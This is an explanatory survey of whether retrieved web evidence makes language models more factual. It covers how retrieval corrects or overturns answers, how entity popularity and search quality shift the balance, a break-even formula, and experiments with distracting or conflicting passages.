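# Does Retrieved Web Evidence Make Language Models More Factual? Effects of Entity Popularity, Ranking Quality and Language

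## How retrieved evidence enters an answer and how its effect is measured

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages of text and adds them to a language model's input before the model answers a question. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its training alone, without retrieved text. It is named after the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge has gaps and errors, and it is not updated after training ends. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term RAG in 2020, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls RAG the default way to supply a model with knowledge that its parameters lack.

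Retrieved text often corrects a wrong answer, but it can also make a right answer wrong. Average accuracy alone does not measure how often either happens.

### One question, step by step

PopQA is a set of about 14,000 short factual questions that Mallen and colleagues (2022) built for *When Not to Trust Language Models*. One question asks who directed the film *Black*. GPT-3 davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, correctly answered Sanjay Leela Bhansali without search.

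A system that uses search first turns the question into a query, either by keeping the user's words unchanged or by rewriting or expanding them. The retriever then compares the query with an index of a large document collection, already cut into passages, and fetches candidate passages. A retriever such as BM25 matches words, which works well for rare names but misses passages that make the same point in different words. A dense retriever converts the query and each passage into lists of numbers and finds the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. This handles paraphrase better, but the comparison is coarse because the system encodes each passage before receiving the query.

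Many systems therefore add a reranker, which reorders the candidates and selects the few that are passed to the model. According to Tang and colleagues, developers tune the retriever for recall, so that the right passage is somewhere among the candidates, and the reranker for precision, so that it ends up near the top. The selected passages usually go into the input as plain text next to the question. In *Retrieval as a Decision*, for instance, Wang, Wei and Ling (2025) supplied the top five passages from Wikipedia, each roughly 1,000 characters long.

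Mallen and colleagues ran a simpler version, with no reranker and only the top paragraph. For the question about *Black*, that paragraph was a biography of Noel Black, an American film and television director, and GPT-3 now answered "Noel Black". A reranker might have moved a passage about the film above the biography, but only if the retriever had fetched one, since later stages can't promote a passage that the retriever missed.

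### Snippets, full pages and agents

Designers of systems that search the open web must also choose how much of each result the model reads. In the search tool behind *InfoAgent* (2025), the search engine's raw snippet, the short text shown under a link, runs to about 20 words. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a large documentation page at about 25,000. A snippet may omit a date or qualifier needed to answer the question, while a full page may bury the answer in unrelated text.

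A model can also be given selected chunks of a page, an option between snippets and whole pages, but the results depend on how the chunks are chosen. In a test reported in *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026), one model answered each question once, and only the packing of the retrieved content varied. Chunks chosen by a reranker beat whole pages by 3.5 to 8.2 accuracy points when the model had room for 256 to 6,144 tokens, and they beat snippets at every length tested. Their advantage over whole pages narrowed above about 8,000 tokens. *Needle in the Web* (2025), a benchmark in which the task is to find a particular page, reports a less favorable result with a cruder method. One agent received only the parts of each page that overlapped the search snippet, and it sometimes failed to return the correct page even though that page was in its list of results.

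An agent here is a model that chooses during the run whether to search, what to search for, which results to open and when to stop. In a fixed pipeline, the designer sets the sequence in advance, even if it includes several rounds. OpenAI's developer documentation describes an interface that always searches the web before answering and another that lets the model decide whether to search. In the second, reasoning models can also open a page or look for text within it. Researchers often limit how much an agent can search. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), for example, allows up to five search queries and five page visits before the final answer.

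When search is turned on in a fixed pipeline, the model receives retrieved text before every answer. With an agent, turning search on may only make it available, so the measured result combines the effect of the evidence with the effect of the model's decisions about when to search.

### Terms for entities, search quality and accuracy

A head entity is a person, place or thing that people write about often, and a tail entity is one they rarely write about. Researchers outside the laboratory that trained a model usually can't count how often an entity appears in its training data, so they use substitutes. Mallen and colleagues used monthly Wikipedia page views.

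Recall@k evaluates the search step by measuring how often the top k passages include one that contains the right answer. The result depends heavily on what counts as success, as Irankhah and Arif (2026) show in *RAGFlip*, a study of what happens when one retriever replaces another. They used 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one passage, and scored the search against passages already judged relevant. With ten passages per question, BM25 found at least one relevant passage for 6,484 questions (88%), but found every relevant passage for only 2,432 (33%). The looser measure counts a search as successful even if the model receives only half of the evidence it needs for a two-part answer.

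Marking a long answer as simply right or wrong is too coarse. Factual precision is the share of an answer's factual claims that are true, or that a chosen reference supports. FActScore is one automated method of estimating it. Precision depends heavily on how unverifiable claims are treated. *LLMpedia* (2026) evaluates an encyclopedia that a language model wrote from its parametric knowledge. Checked against Wikipedia, 86.0% of the claims were true, 0.8% were false and 13.3% were unverifiable. The reported precision is 98.6%, which is possible only if the unverifiable claims are left out. Answer length also affects precision. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) finds that a model made to write at length on one topic runs short of reliable facts and adds doubtful ones. Search can therefore change precision just by making answers longer or shorter.

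A lower-resource language has relatively little web text, training data and labelled search data (queries paired with passages that people have judged relevant), however many people speak it. This shortage can weaken both the model and the retriever, which makes it hard to tell which caused a wrong answer.

### Two flows behind one average

A corrected answer is wrong without retrieval and right with it. An overturned answer is right without retrieval and wrong with it. Score each question +1 if retrieval corrects it, −1 if retrieval overturns it and 0 if its status stays the same. The average of those scores is the change in accuracy:

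**net effect = corrected answers − overturned answers**, each as a share of all questions.

*LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) applies the same subtraction to a single passage, defining its usefulness as the model's accuracy with the passage minus the model's accuracy without it.

Suppose, as an invented case, that a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right without search. Search corrects 15 answers and overturns 8.

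| | Right with search | Wrong with search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 52 | 8 (overturned) | 60 |
| Wrong without search | 15 (corrected) | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

Accuracy on 100 questions rises from 60% to 67% when retrieval corrects 15 wrong answers and overturns 8 right ones. Correcting 7 and overturning none would produce the same gain, so the change in accuracy alone doesn't show how many right answers were lost.

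The table also shows that search corrected 15 of the 40 wrong answers (37.5%) and overturned 8 of the 60 right ones (13.3%). If those rates held for a stronger model that gets 80 of the 100 right on its own, search would correct 7.5 answers and overturn 10.7, for a net loss of about 3 points. Search would lower the accuracy of any model that scores above about 74% without it. Real rates would not stay constant, since the questions that a stronger model still misses are probably harder to correct. But the calculation shows how the same search system can help one model and harm another.

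On PopQA, Mallen and colleagues found that retrieval corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and turned another 10% from right to wrong, a net gain of 7 points. The top retrieved paragraph contained the right answer for 88% of the corrected questions but only 14% of the questions that became wrong. Wang and colleagues tested a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that always retrieving lowered accuracy from 20.0% to 14.6% on PopQA questions and from 60.8% to 57.6% on TriviaQA. Their model, retriever and indexed text all differed from those in the GPT-3 experiment, so the effect of retrieval depends on more than the question set. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) reports a positive average gain on all three of its datasets, but a negative gain on more than 30% of the HotpotQA questions. Because its scores are graded rather than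 simply right or wrong, some of those losses may be answers that became slightly worse, not wrong.

Sample size deserves more attention than it usually gets. Irankhah and Arif count corrected and overturned answers in the same way for retriever upgrades, and their variance formula also applies here. With n questions, a corrected share c and an overturned share o, the variance of the net count is n[c + o − (c − o)²]. For the invented case, 100 questions give a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +16 points, which would not establish that search helped. With 1,000 questions and the same shares, the interval shrinks to about +4 to +10. The interval widens when search corrects and overturns more answers, even if the net effect stays the same.

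The table does not show when an answer changes but stays wrong. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) describes such cases alongside clear corrections, such as a model that changed the date of the first Australian prime minister's election from 1977 to 1901 after retrieving text. The table also does not show when the answer key is incomplete. When asked who produced the film *The Faculty*, GPT-3 named Elizabeth Avellan and Robert Rodriguez without search, but only Avellan with it. Avellan did produce the film, but the key listed only Rodriguez, so the second answer counted as overturned.

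### Relevant, faithful and true

A passage is relevant if it is on the topic of the query. An answer is faithful if the passage supports it, and true if it matches the facts, regardless of what the passage contains. None of these three properties guarantees another.

A retriever scores passages by relevance, but a passage can score high and still be useless. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) bases its test on this, using the highest-scoring passage that lacks the answer as a "distractor". Below, a distracting passage means one that is on topic, lacks the answer and also draws the model towards a wrong answer.

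An answer can be faithful to the retrieved text and still be false. Another PopQA question is about the occupation of Michael Shelley, a singer-songwriter. GPT-3 answered it correctly without search. When the retriever returned a biography of an American applied mathematician with the same name, the model answered that Shelley is an applied mathematician. The biography supports that answer and is accurate about the mathematician, but the question is about the singer-songwriter. The answer "Noel Black" is also false, but it is not faithful either, because the biography retrieved for that question never mentions a film called *Black*.

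A model can also base a correct answer on an irrelevant passage. PopQA includes a question about which country Pierre, the city in South Dakota, is in. Without retrieval, GPT-3 placed it in France. When the retriever supplied a paragraph about a basketball player surnamed Pierre, the model answered "the United States", which counts as a corrected answer.

An article worded like a good source still needs checking. *LLMpedia* compares its encyclopedia with Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from the company xAI, on 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia subjects. Grokipedia's wording was much closer to Wikipedia's, but 1.8% of its claims were false when checked against Wikipedia, compared with 0.8% for LLMpedia. An accurate citation also does not show that the answer came from the cited source because, as Tang and colleagues point out, a model may attach a supporting source to something it had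 already learned in training.

### What each kind of study can show

Experiments that sort questions by popularity show how the two flows vary with it. Retrieval tends to help most with tail entities, though popularity may stand in for other differences between questions. Researchers can get closer to a cause by keeping the question fixed, removing or altering the evidence, and checking whether the answer changes with it. This is the natural way to study a knowledge conflict, in which a passage disagrees with the model's parametric knowledge or with another passage, but the altered texts may not resemble what a search engine returns. Comparisons with search on and off measure the whole effect of a real search system, but their results depend on the questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reports that search generally raises accuracy on answerable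 questions but makes models worse at declining unanswerable ones, a harm that a test with only answerable questions would miss. Multilingual ranking experiments vary the order or language of the passages to show whether weaker search outside English affects the final answer. Other tests separate search errors from reading errors by giving the model oracle evidence, meaning evidence known to be right. The model may still answer correctly from memory, so these tests also need a run without evidence. Observing deployed chatbots comes closest to measuring what users receive. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting to six commercial systems. Each system has its own search, ranking and writing stages, and an outside observer can only partly tell which stage went wrong.

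## Experiments that sort questions by how well known the subject is

The finding that retrieval helps with obscure subjects but can hurt with famous ones comes from PopQA, a set of questions that Mallen and colleagues built from Wikidata. Wikidata is a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. They chose 16 relations, such as occupation, director and capital, and wrote a question template for each. A random draw would have produced mostly obscure subjects, so they made well-known ones more likely to be selected. They tested ten models, ranging from OPT and GPT-Neo models with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 davinci-003. They counted an answer as correct if it contained any accepted answer.

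Without retrieval, accuracy generally rose with the subject's page views, most strongly in the largest models. GPT-3 answered about 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 with the least popular subjects. On those 4,000, a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, only four points below the far larger GPT-3. Larger models had mainly gained knowledge of popular subjects. Accuracy did not rise with popularity on questions about which country something is in, probably because a model can often guess the country from the name.

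The team then used either BM25 or Contriever, a dense retriever, to select one paragraph from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for each question, and gave it to the model. With Contriever's paragraphs, a GPT-Neo model of 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 without retrieval on the 4,000 least popular questions. GPT-3 itself did clearly better with retrieval on less popular subjects, but did as well or better without it on more popular ones. For that comparison, the team ranked subjects by popularity within each relation, so an easy relation such as country can't produce the pattern by itself.

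### Why GPT-3 lost right answers

*When Not to Trust Language Models* groups GPT-3's answers by whether they were correct with and without the paragraph Contriever retrieved, and reports the retriever's recall@1 for each group.

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 24% of questions (recall@1 0.83) | 10%, overturned (0.14) |
| Wrong without retrieval | 17%, corrected (0.88) | 49% (0.11) |

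Adding the first row gives 34% accuracy without retrieval, and adding the first column gives 41% with it.

Multiplying each share by its recall@1 shows approximately how GPT-3 responded to paragraphs with and without the answer (the inputs are rounded). When GPT-3 already knew the answer, it stayed right 93% of the time if the paragraph contained the answer, but only 32% of the time if it didn't. Retrieval overturned correct answers on 10% of questions, and paragraphs without the answer accounted for 8.6 of those 10 percentage points.

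Many of these paragraphs were about the wrong person or thing, as with Noel Black and Michael Shelley. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training retrievers on rare entities, describes a similar case in which Contriever was given a question about the birthplace of Pope John XIX and returned a page about John X of Antioch, a living patriarch born in Syria.

The table shows how GPT-3 lost right answers, but it pools subjects of every popularity. Retrieval might do more harm on questions about popular subjects because the model has more right answers to lose, which is always true. Search may also work worse for these subjects, but that depends on the retriever. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the top ten passages for a PopQA question contained the answer. BM25 succeeded for 62.6% of questions about the rarest subjects and 53.8% of those about the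 most frequent, while Contriever's rate rose from 52.3% to 80.0%. BM25 matches words, so when a name is common it has many passages to choose from, and most of them are about something other than the fact in question.

### Rare facts about famous people

A subject's popularity is a crude guide to whether a model knows a particular fact about it. George H. W. Bush is famous, but most text about him does not mention where he studied. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (Maekawa, Iso and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts how often a subject appears in facts stated in the opening sections of Wikipedia articles, and how often it appears there with a particular relation, such as "educated at". Its dataset, WiTQA, has 14,837 questions on 32 relations, sampled so that very common and very rare pairs of subject and relation are both well represented.

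Bush ranks at about the 90th percentile of subjects in WiTQA, but "Bush, educated at" ranks at only about the 42nd percentile of subject-relation pairs. GPT-3.5 correctly answered Yale from memory. BM25 then retrieved a passage about his presidential library, which is on the Texas A&M campus, and the model changed its answer to Texas A&M. The passage matches the question well because it is about the right man and names a university, but it doesn't answer the question.

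The reverse case is a common fact about an obscure subject. If a novelist appears in only a handful of texts and nearly all of them call her a novelist, a model may learn her occupation along with her name. Retrieval is also easy, because almost any passage about her gives her occupation. For Bush, the retriever must find the few passages about his education among the very many that mention him.

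Maekawa and colleagues split the questions at the median of each count and compared how often ten models could recall the answer with how often retrieved passages contained it. The results below compare the models with BM25.

| | Subject appears often | Subject appears rarely |
|---|---|---|
| **Pair appears often** | GPT models exceed 80% from memory; only small models need retrieval | Large models match or beat BM25 |
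| **Pair appears rarely** | Large models match or beat BM25; passages contain the answer less than 60% of the time | Even GPT models struggle; retrieval generally helps all models |

The top left and bottom right cells agree with PopQA. The other two show where a rule based only on the subject goes wrong. A large model may need no help with an obscure subject's best-known fact, and search is least reliable for a famous subject's lesser-known facts. But the thresholds are low. A subject counts as frequent if it appears more than 12 times and a pair if it appears more than 5 times, so the "frequent" group includes many subjects that few people have heard of.

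GTR and BGE, two dense retrievers trained on question-answering data, avoided BM25's weakness. In all four groups, they found the answer more often than any of the models recalled it. The researchers attribute this to training on questions about Wikipedia, which is also WiTQA's source. Even so, GPT-3.5 did worse with these retrievers than without them on questions about the most common pairs. A passage known to support the answer helped at every level of popularity, which suggests that search errors were the main cause of the loss.

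Refusals may account for part of that loss. GPT models often replied that the context did not provide the information, and WiTQA counts such a reply as wrong even if the model had known the answer. For a user, a refusal is less harmful than a confident wrong answer such as "Texas A&M". *CRAG* (2024), a benchmark for retrieval systems, accounts for this difference by subtracting the share of false answers from the share of correct ones. The best model it tested had 34% accuracy without retrieval, and simple retrieval systems reached 44%. After the subtraction, the best model scored 20% without retrieval, and none of the simple retrieval systems scored higher, because their additional false answers canceled the gain in correct ones.

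### An experiment that found gains at every frequency

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) found that retrieval helped at every level of frequency, including the highest. Frequency here is the number of training documents that mention both the main entity in a question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, these are documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is noisy. In a manual check of 300 such documents, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

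Accuracy without retrieval rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, went from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to more than 55% on questions with about 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, the team trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many such documents. This is stronger evidence than PopQA's page views, because rare questions might have been harder for other reasons, although human readers given the source text did best on the rarest ones.

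For the retrieval test, Kandpal and colleagues gave GPT-Neo models three paragraphs retrieved with BM25 for each question from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Retrieval improved the models' answers across the whole range from common to rare facts, with the largest gains on rare ones.

The clearest difference from the GPT-3 result is that GPT-Neo models know much less than GPT-3, so they have fewer right answers for retrieval to overturn. The same pattern appears on PopQA. When Mallen and colleagues tuned a popularity cut-off above which the system skipped retrieval, the smallest models still retrieved for almost every question, while GPT-3 with BM25 retrieved for only 40%. The two studies therefore largely agree about weak models, and Kandpal and colleagues did not test GPT-3 with retrieval.

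Model strength does not explain everything. For the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, which belongs to the family that gained throughout on Natural Questions, the best PopQA cut-off still skipped retrieval for more than a fifth of the questions. Several other features of the design could account for this:

- Three paragraphs are more likely to include the answer than one.
- The Natural Questions prompts began with worked examples, each with at least one paragraph that contained the answer. These could teach a model to find answers in the text. PopQA's examples for GPT-NeoX were questions and answers, and GPT-3 had no examples.
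- A real search query often contains several clues. A PopQA template may give the retriever little more than a short, ambiguous name, as in "Who was the director of Black?"
- The two studies sort questions differently. Bush's education belongs near the top of a list ordered by page views, but it could fall much lower in one ordered by documents that mention both Bush and Yale. Losses on rare facts about famous people would then be mixed with questions on which retrieval usually helps.

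Neither team changed these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

### A break-even rule

A short calculation shows how the strength of the model and the quality of the search combine. It is an illustration, not a model fitted to data. Let:

- **k** be the model's accuracy without retrieval
- **r** be the chance that the retrieved passage is good, meaning that it contains the answer
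- **g** be the model's accuracy when the passage is good
- **s** be the chance that a correct memory survives a bad passage.

With probability r the passage is good, and the model then answers correctly with probability g. With probability 1 − r the passage is bad, and the model is right only if it already knew the answer and that memory survives, which has probability ks. Therefore:

**accuracy with retrieval = rg + (1 − r)ks**

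Retrieval helps when this is greater than k. Collecting the terms in k gives:

**k < rg / (1 − (1 − r)s)**

Suppose g is 0.95 and s is 0.5. If 60% of passages are good, retrieval lowers the accuracy of any model that scores above about 71% on its own. If 90% are good, that threshold rises to 90%.

| Accuracy without retrieval | With retrieval, r = 0.6 | With retrieval, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 86.5% |
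| 50% | 67% | 88% |
| 80% | 73% | 89.5% |
| 95% | 76% | 90.3% |

With the weaker search, a model that answers 20% of questions correctly from memory gains 41 points, and one that answers 80% correctly loses 7. Retrieval can therefore hurt accuracy on head entities even if search works equally well for famous and obscure subjects. The threshold also depends on how often the model keeps a correct answer from memory after reading a bad passage. If it always did (s = 1), the threshold would equal g, and retrieval would hurt only a model whose memory was more accurate than its reading. If it never did (s = 0), the threshold would fall to rg, or 0.57 with the weaker search.

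The rule assumes that r does not depend on k, and that a bad passage never corrects an error. GPT-3's results on PopQA violate the first assumption. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer for about 63% of the questions that GPT-3 answered correctly without retrieval, but for only 31% of those it got wrong. Good paragraphs were therefore more common where no correction was needed, which reduced both the number of answers corrected and the number overturned. The second assumption is closer to the truth, since bad paragraphs corrected fewer than 5% of GPT-3's errors. The rule also uses a single g, but good paragraphs led to a right answer 93% of the time when GPT-3 was right without retrieval and 74% of the time when it was wrong.

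Despite this, the rule comes close to the overall PopQA result. GPT-3's average values (r = 0.42, g = 0.84 and s = 0.32) put the threshold at about 43% and predict 41% accuracy with retrieval, which matches the measured figure. The match is partly luck, because the errors in the assumptions nearly cancel. GPT-3 averaged 34% without retrieval, which is below the threshold, so retrieval helped overall. Retrieval would lower accuracy on a group of popular subjects where GPT-3 alone scored well above 43%, unless the retriever also did better on that group.

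A single r can hide large differences between entities. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) used each entity's Wikidata neighbors as queries and measured how often that entity appeared in the top 50 of 800 candidates. Contriever found the right entity about 11% of the time on average. Across retrievers, some entities were consistently easy to find and others were persistently missed. The paper could predict much of this variation from the numbers a retriever assigns to an entity. It did not sort entities by popularity, so the result doesn't show whether the missed ones are mostly obscure.

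The scores Zhang and colleagues report for PopQA's most frequent subjects are a better test of the rule, because the questions stay the same while the model and retriever change.

| Model | From memory | With BM25 | With Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 18.2% | 24.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 28.9% | 29.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.9% | 30.1% | 39.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.3% | 42.6% | 52.7% |

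As the models' own accuracy rises, BM25's effect falls from a gain of 6.3 points to a loss of 7.7, and Contriever's gain shrinks from 20.9 points to 2.4. The rule predicts both patterns. BM25 did not hurt the two GPT-Neo models even on these popular subjects, which supports model strength as an explanation for the different results on PopQA and Natural Questions.

Retrieval does not always help a model that can answer few questions on its own, though, because such a model may also use the retrieved passages badly. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters that could answer 18.5% of the questions without retrieval. Ordinary retrieval lowered its accuracy on those questions by 51.2 points and raised it on the rest by 8.0 points, for a net loss of about 3 points. At those rates, retrieval would help only a model that could answer less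 than 13.5% of the questions on its own. Even when the passages contained the answer, accuracy on the questions the model could already answer fell by 41.6 points. The scoring requires an exact match, so some of these losses may be correct answers in different words.

### Does the harm persist in newer models?

Retrieval still harms answers about head entities in some tests from 2025 and 2026, but not in all, and a better retriever can remove the harm. The size of the effect in current systems is unknown because no one has directly repeated PopQA on a leading 2026 model with real search results and separate counts of corrected and overturned answers for each level of popularity.

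The experiments by Zhang and colleagues come closest to PopQA's design, although they use older models. Their own retriever, which they trained on questions about rare entities, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 18.7 points for the rarest subjects, 6.5 for the middle group and 1.8 for the most frequent. BM25 raised accuracy by 7.8 points for the rarest subjects but lowered it by 4.6 for the middle group and 7.7 for the most frequent. On EntityQuestions, a similar dataset, BM25 lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on frequent subjects by only 1.2 points.

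In a test of newer models, retrieval greatly improved some scores on questions about obscure people but lowered some on questions about famous ones. *ADAM* (Cekinmez, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2025) tested models including Gemini Flash 2.5 and Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions about some 1,650 people in three tiers of popularity. On simple recall questions about the least-known people, text-only scores without retrieval ranged from 18.9% to 86.5%, while every score with retrieval was at least 86.5%. On questions that required applying a fact about the best-known people, the highest score fell from 97.2% without retrieval to 93.4% with it. A model that is already right 97% of the time has few errors to correct, so even rare mistakes in search or reading will outweigh the corrections. The test probably understates ordinary search errors, because the researchers chose the people from the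 same biographical database that the retriever searched.

At least some models also still recall fewer facts from memory about less popular entities. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorts entities into three popularity groups by the number of statements available about each one, and compares what models can state about them. GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the expected facts for the least popular group and 39% for the most popular. The share of its claims that were correct hardly changed, at 76% and 79%, so popularity affected how much it could state more than how often it was wrong. Llama 4 Scout produced about 8% of the expected facts in both groups.

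Even the strongest models may struggle to recall obscure facts they learned in training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and concluded that the best had encoded more than 95% of them. Failures to recall encoded facts were concentrated among the rare ones, and letting a model reason before answering could help. If reasoning makes models more accurate on obscure subjects without retrieval, retrieval has less to add, and those subjects move closer to the break-even point.

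Some recent studies count the answers that retrieval fixes or breaks without sorting them by popularity. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a small model that looks up facts as it writes. On a set of 1,399 PopQA questions, forcing a lookup fixed 101 wrong answers and broke 63 right ones, a net gain of 2.7 points. *Co-LMLM* also examines 45 errors from the model's normal operation, of which 32 came from retrieving the wrong information and only 1 from misusing the right information. Some of the errors came from ambiguous questions, such as "Who is the author of Rage?", since at least five books have that title.

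*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested models on multi-step science questions. On average, repeated rounds of retrieval overturned 6.7% of the answers that models had right without any context, compared with 29% for GPT-3 on PopQA (10 of the 34 points). The drop is encouraging, but it can't be credited to newer models alone, because the questions and search procedures also differ.

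*From Facts to Folklore* (Chowdhury, Haque and colleagues, 2025) appears to be an exception to the head-entity pattern. It sorted 5,265 terms from Bengali Wikipedia into five groups by page views and tested six models, including GPT-4o, with and without the Wikipedia description from which each question had been generated. Adding the description improved accuracy in every group, including the most popular, and raised GPT-4o's overall score from 38% to 78%. The researchers conclude that Bengali questions need context regardless of popularity. However, every passage was relevant by design, so r in the break-even rule is close to 1, and retrieval helps any model that answers less accurately from memory than from a relevant passage. The experiment shows that these models knew too little about even popular Bengali subjects. A real Bengali search system would sometimes return the wrong passage,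 so it could help much less on well-known subjects or even reduce accuracy.

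## Experiments that control what the passage says

On PopQA, GPT-3 kept only 32% of its correct answers when the retrieved paragraph lacked the answer, but that figure averages over all such paragraphs, including harmless ones. Researchers hold the question fixed and vary the accompanying passage to find out which passages cause the model to lose correct answers.

For the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?", a researcher could add any of the passages below. The example about his son comes from *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025), and the others are invented.

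| Passage | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | A page about baking bread | Whether extra text is harmful in itself |
| On topic, without the answer | A sentence giving the birth date of Lincoln's son Robert | Whether the model mistakes a nearby fact for the answer |
| Contradicting | "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1819" | Whether the model keeps an answer it already knows |
| False but persuasive | A fluent, detailed biography built around the year 1819 | Whether the quality of the writing matters |

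Some researchers take these passages from real search results, and others have a language model write them. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), for example, prompts a model to write a long document that echoes a problem's surface details without changing its correct answer.

### Unrelated and on-topic documents

Extra text could do harm by lengthening the input or by resembling an answer. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these effects using 270 questions about 85 long documents. They always gave the model the document containing the answer, then added two or four others. The added documents were either on the same topic but without the answer, or drawn at random from the sets collected for other questions.

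| Added documents | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| 2 random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| 2 on-topic | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| 4 random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| 4 on-topic | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

On-topic documents lowered gpt-5-mini's accuracy by 3 to 4 points more than random ones did, and the difference is statistically significant when results for the two set sizes are pooled. Length may explain part of the gap, because the on-topic sets contained about 6% to 11% more text. The other two models show no consistent pattern.

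*MUDDLE* is also a mild test. The right document is always present, and the prompt instructs the model to use only the documents, so the results don't show what happens to an answer the model learned in training.

### How *The Distracting Effect* scores a passage

Amiraz and colleagues gave a model one passage that lacked the answer and nothing else to read. They told it to answer from the passage, or to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain an answer. The score is:

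**distracting effect = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE"**

A score near 0 means the model almost always identifies the passage as unhelpful, and a score near 1 means it almost always answers anyway. To make sure the passages lacked the answer, the team removed any that contained it word for word or that a separate model judged to imply it.

The score does not measure whether the answer is wrong, so a model that ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory gets the same high score as one that the passage misled. The researchers therefore use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question, since a tendency to answer from memory should raise all of those scores similarly.

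They also tested whether high-scoring passages cause more errors. Seven open models answered questions from Natural Questions, first with the right passage alone and then with one distractor added. Distractors that scored below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, while those above 0.8 lowered it by 5.9 to 11.5 points. The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, had the smallest loss from the high-scoring distractors, at 5.9 points.

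One question asks which movie features the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage names *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distractor, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for the experiment, mentions *Smokey and the Bandit II* but calls the connection a popular misconception. Falcon-3-3B, a small model, was given both passages and answered *Smokey and the Bandit II* despite the denial. A distracting passage can therefore mislead a model without asserting anything false.

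This distractor scored 1.0 for Falcon-3-3B but only 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. But the models' scores were strongly correlated across the whole test, so passages that distract one model tend to distract the others.

### Why better search can make the remaining errors worse

Amiraz and colleagues then scored the wrong passages that a real search returned. They ran questions from four datasets, including PopQA, through a dense retriever over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and excluded every passage that contained the answer. The average distracting effect was highest at the top of the ranking and declined at lower ranks. Adding a reranker raised it in the top five positions. They also cite Jin and colleagues (2024), who found that models make more mistakes when given wrong passages from a strong retriever than from a weak one.

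A good search system easily filters out passages that have little to do with the question. The wrong passages that remain near the top have the right names, the right topic and often the right type of fact, like the passage that led GPT-3.5 to answer "Texas A&M" for George H. W. Bush. Those features can lead the model to a wrong answer for the same reason they led the search system to rank the passages highly.

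In the break-even rule, a search upgrade therefore raises r, the chance that the passage contains the answer, but may lower s, the chance that a model that knows the answer still gives it after reading a bad passage. Suppose, using invented values, that an upgrade raises r from 0.60 to 0.65 and lowers s from 0.5 to 0.3, while accuracy with a good passage stays at 0.95.

| Accuracy without retrieval | With the old search | With the new search |
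|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 64% |
| 80% | 73% | 70% |

The upgrade helps the weaker model and harms the stronger one, but a large enough improvement in search would help both. If r rose to 0.90, the stronger model would reach at least 85.5% even if bad passages always made it abandon a correct remembered answer. The harmful case may also be uncommon. GPT-3.5 did much better with Contriever than with BM25 on PopQA's most frequent subjects. Amiraz and colleagues did not measure how often a model keeps a correct remembered answer after reading a bad passage.

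A passage's rank in the search results is different from its position in the prompt. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, found that position made little difference with real search results, although controlled tests often find that models use text better in some positions than in others. More than 60% of queries had at least one highly distracting passage in the top ten, and a favorable position strengthens the effect of a distracting passage as well as a relevant one. Arranging passages according to which positions the model uses best worked no better than shuffling them. Rank seems to matter mainly because it determines which passages the model receives.

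### Do models keep their own answer or follow the text?

Studies of knowledge conflict have reached opposite conclusions about whether models follow the passage or their memory. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the right name in a passage with a wrong one and concluded that models rely too much on memory. Their models kept the remembered answer in up to 20% of cases on Natural Questions and up to 75% on NewsQA, according to Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. Xie and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model write a fluent false passage, and models followed it about 96% of the time, according to Jeripity Venkata (2026) in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*.

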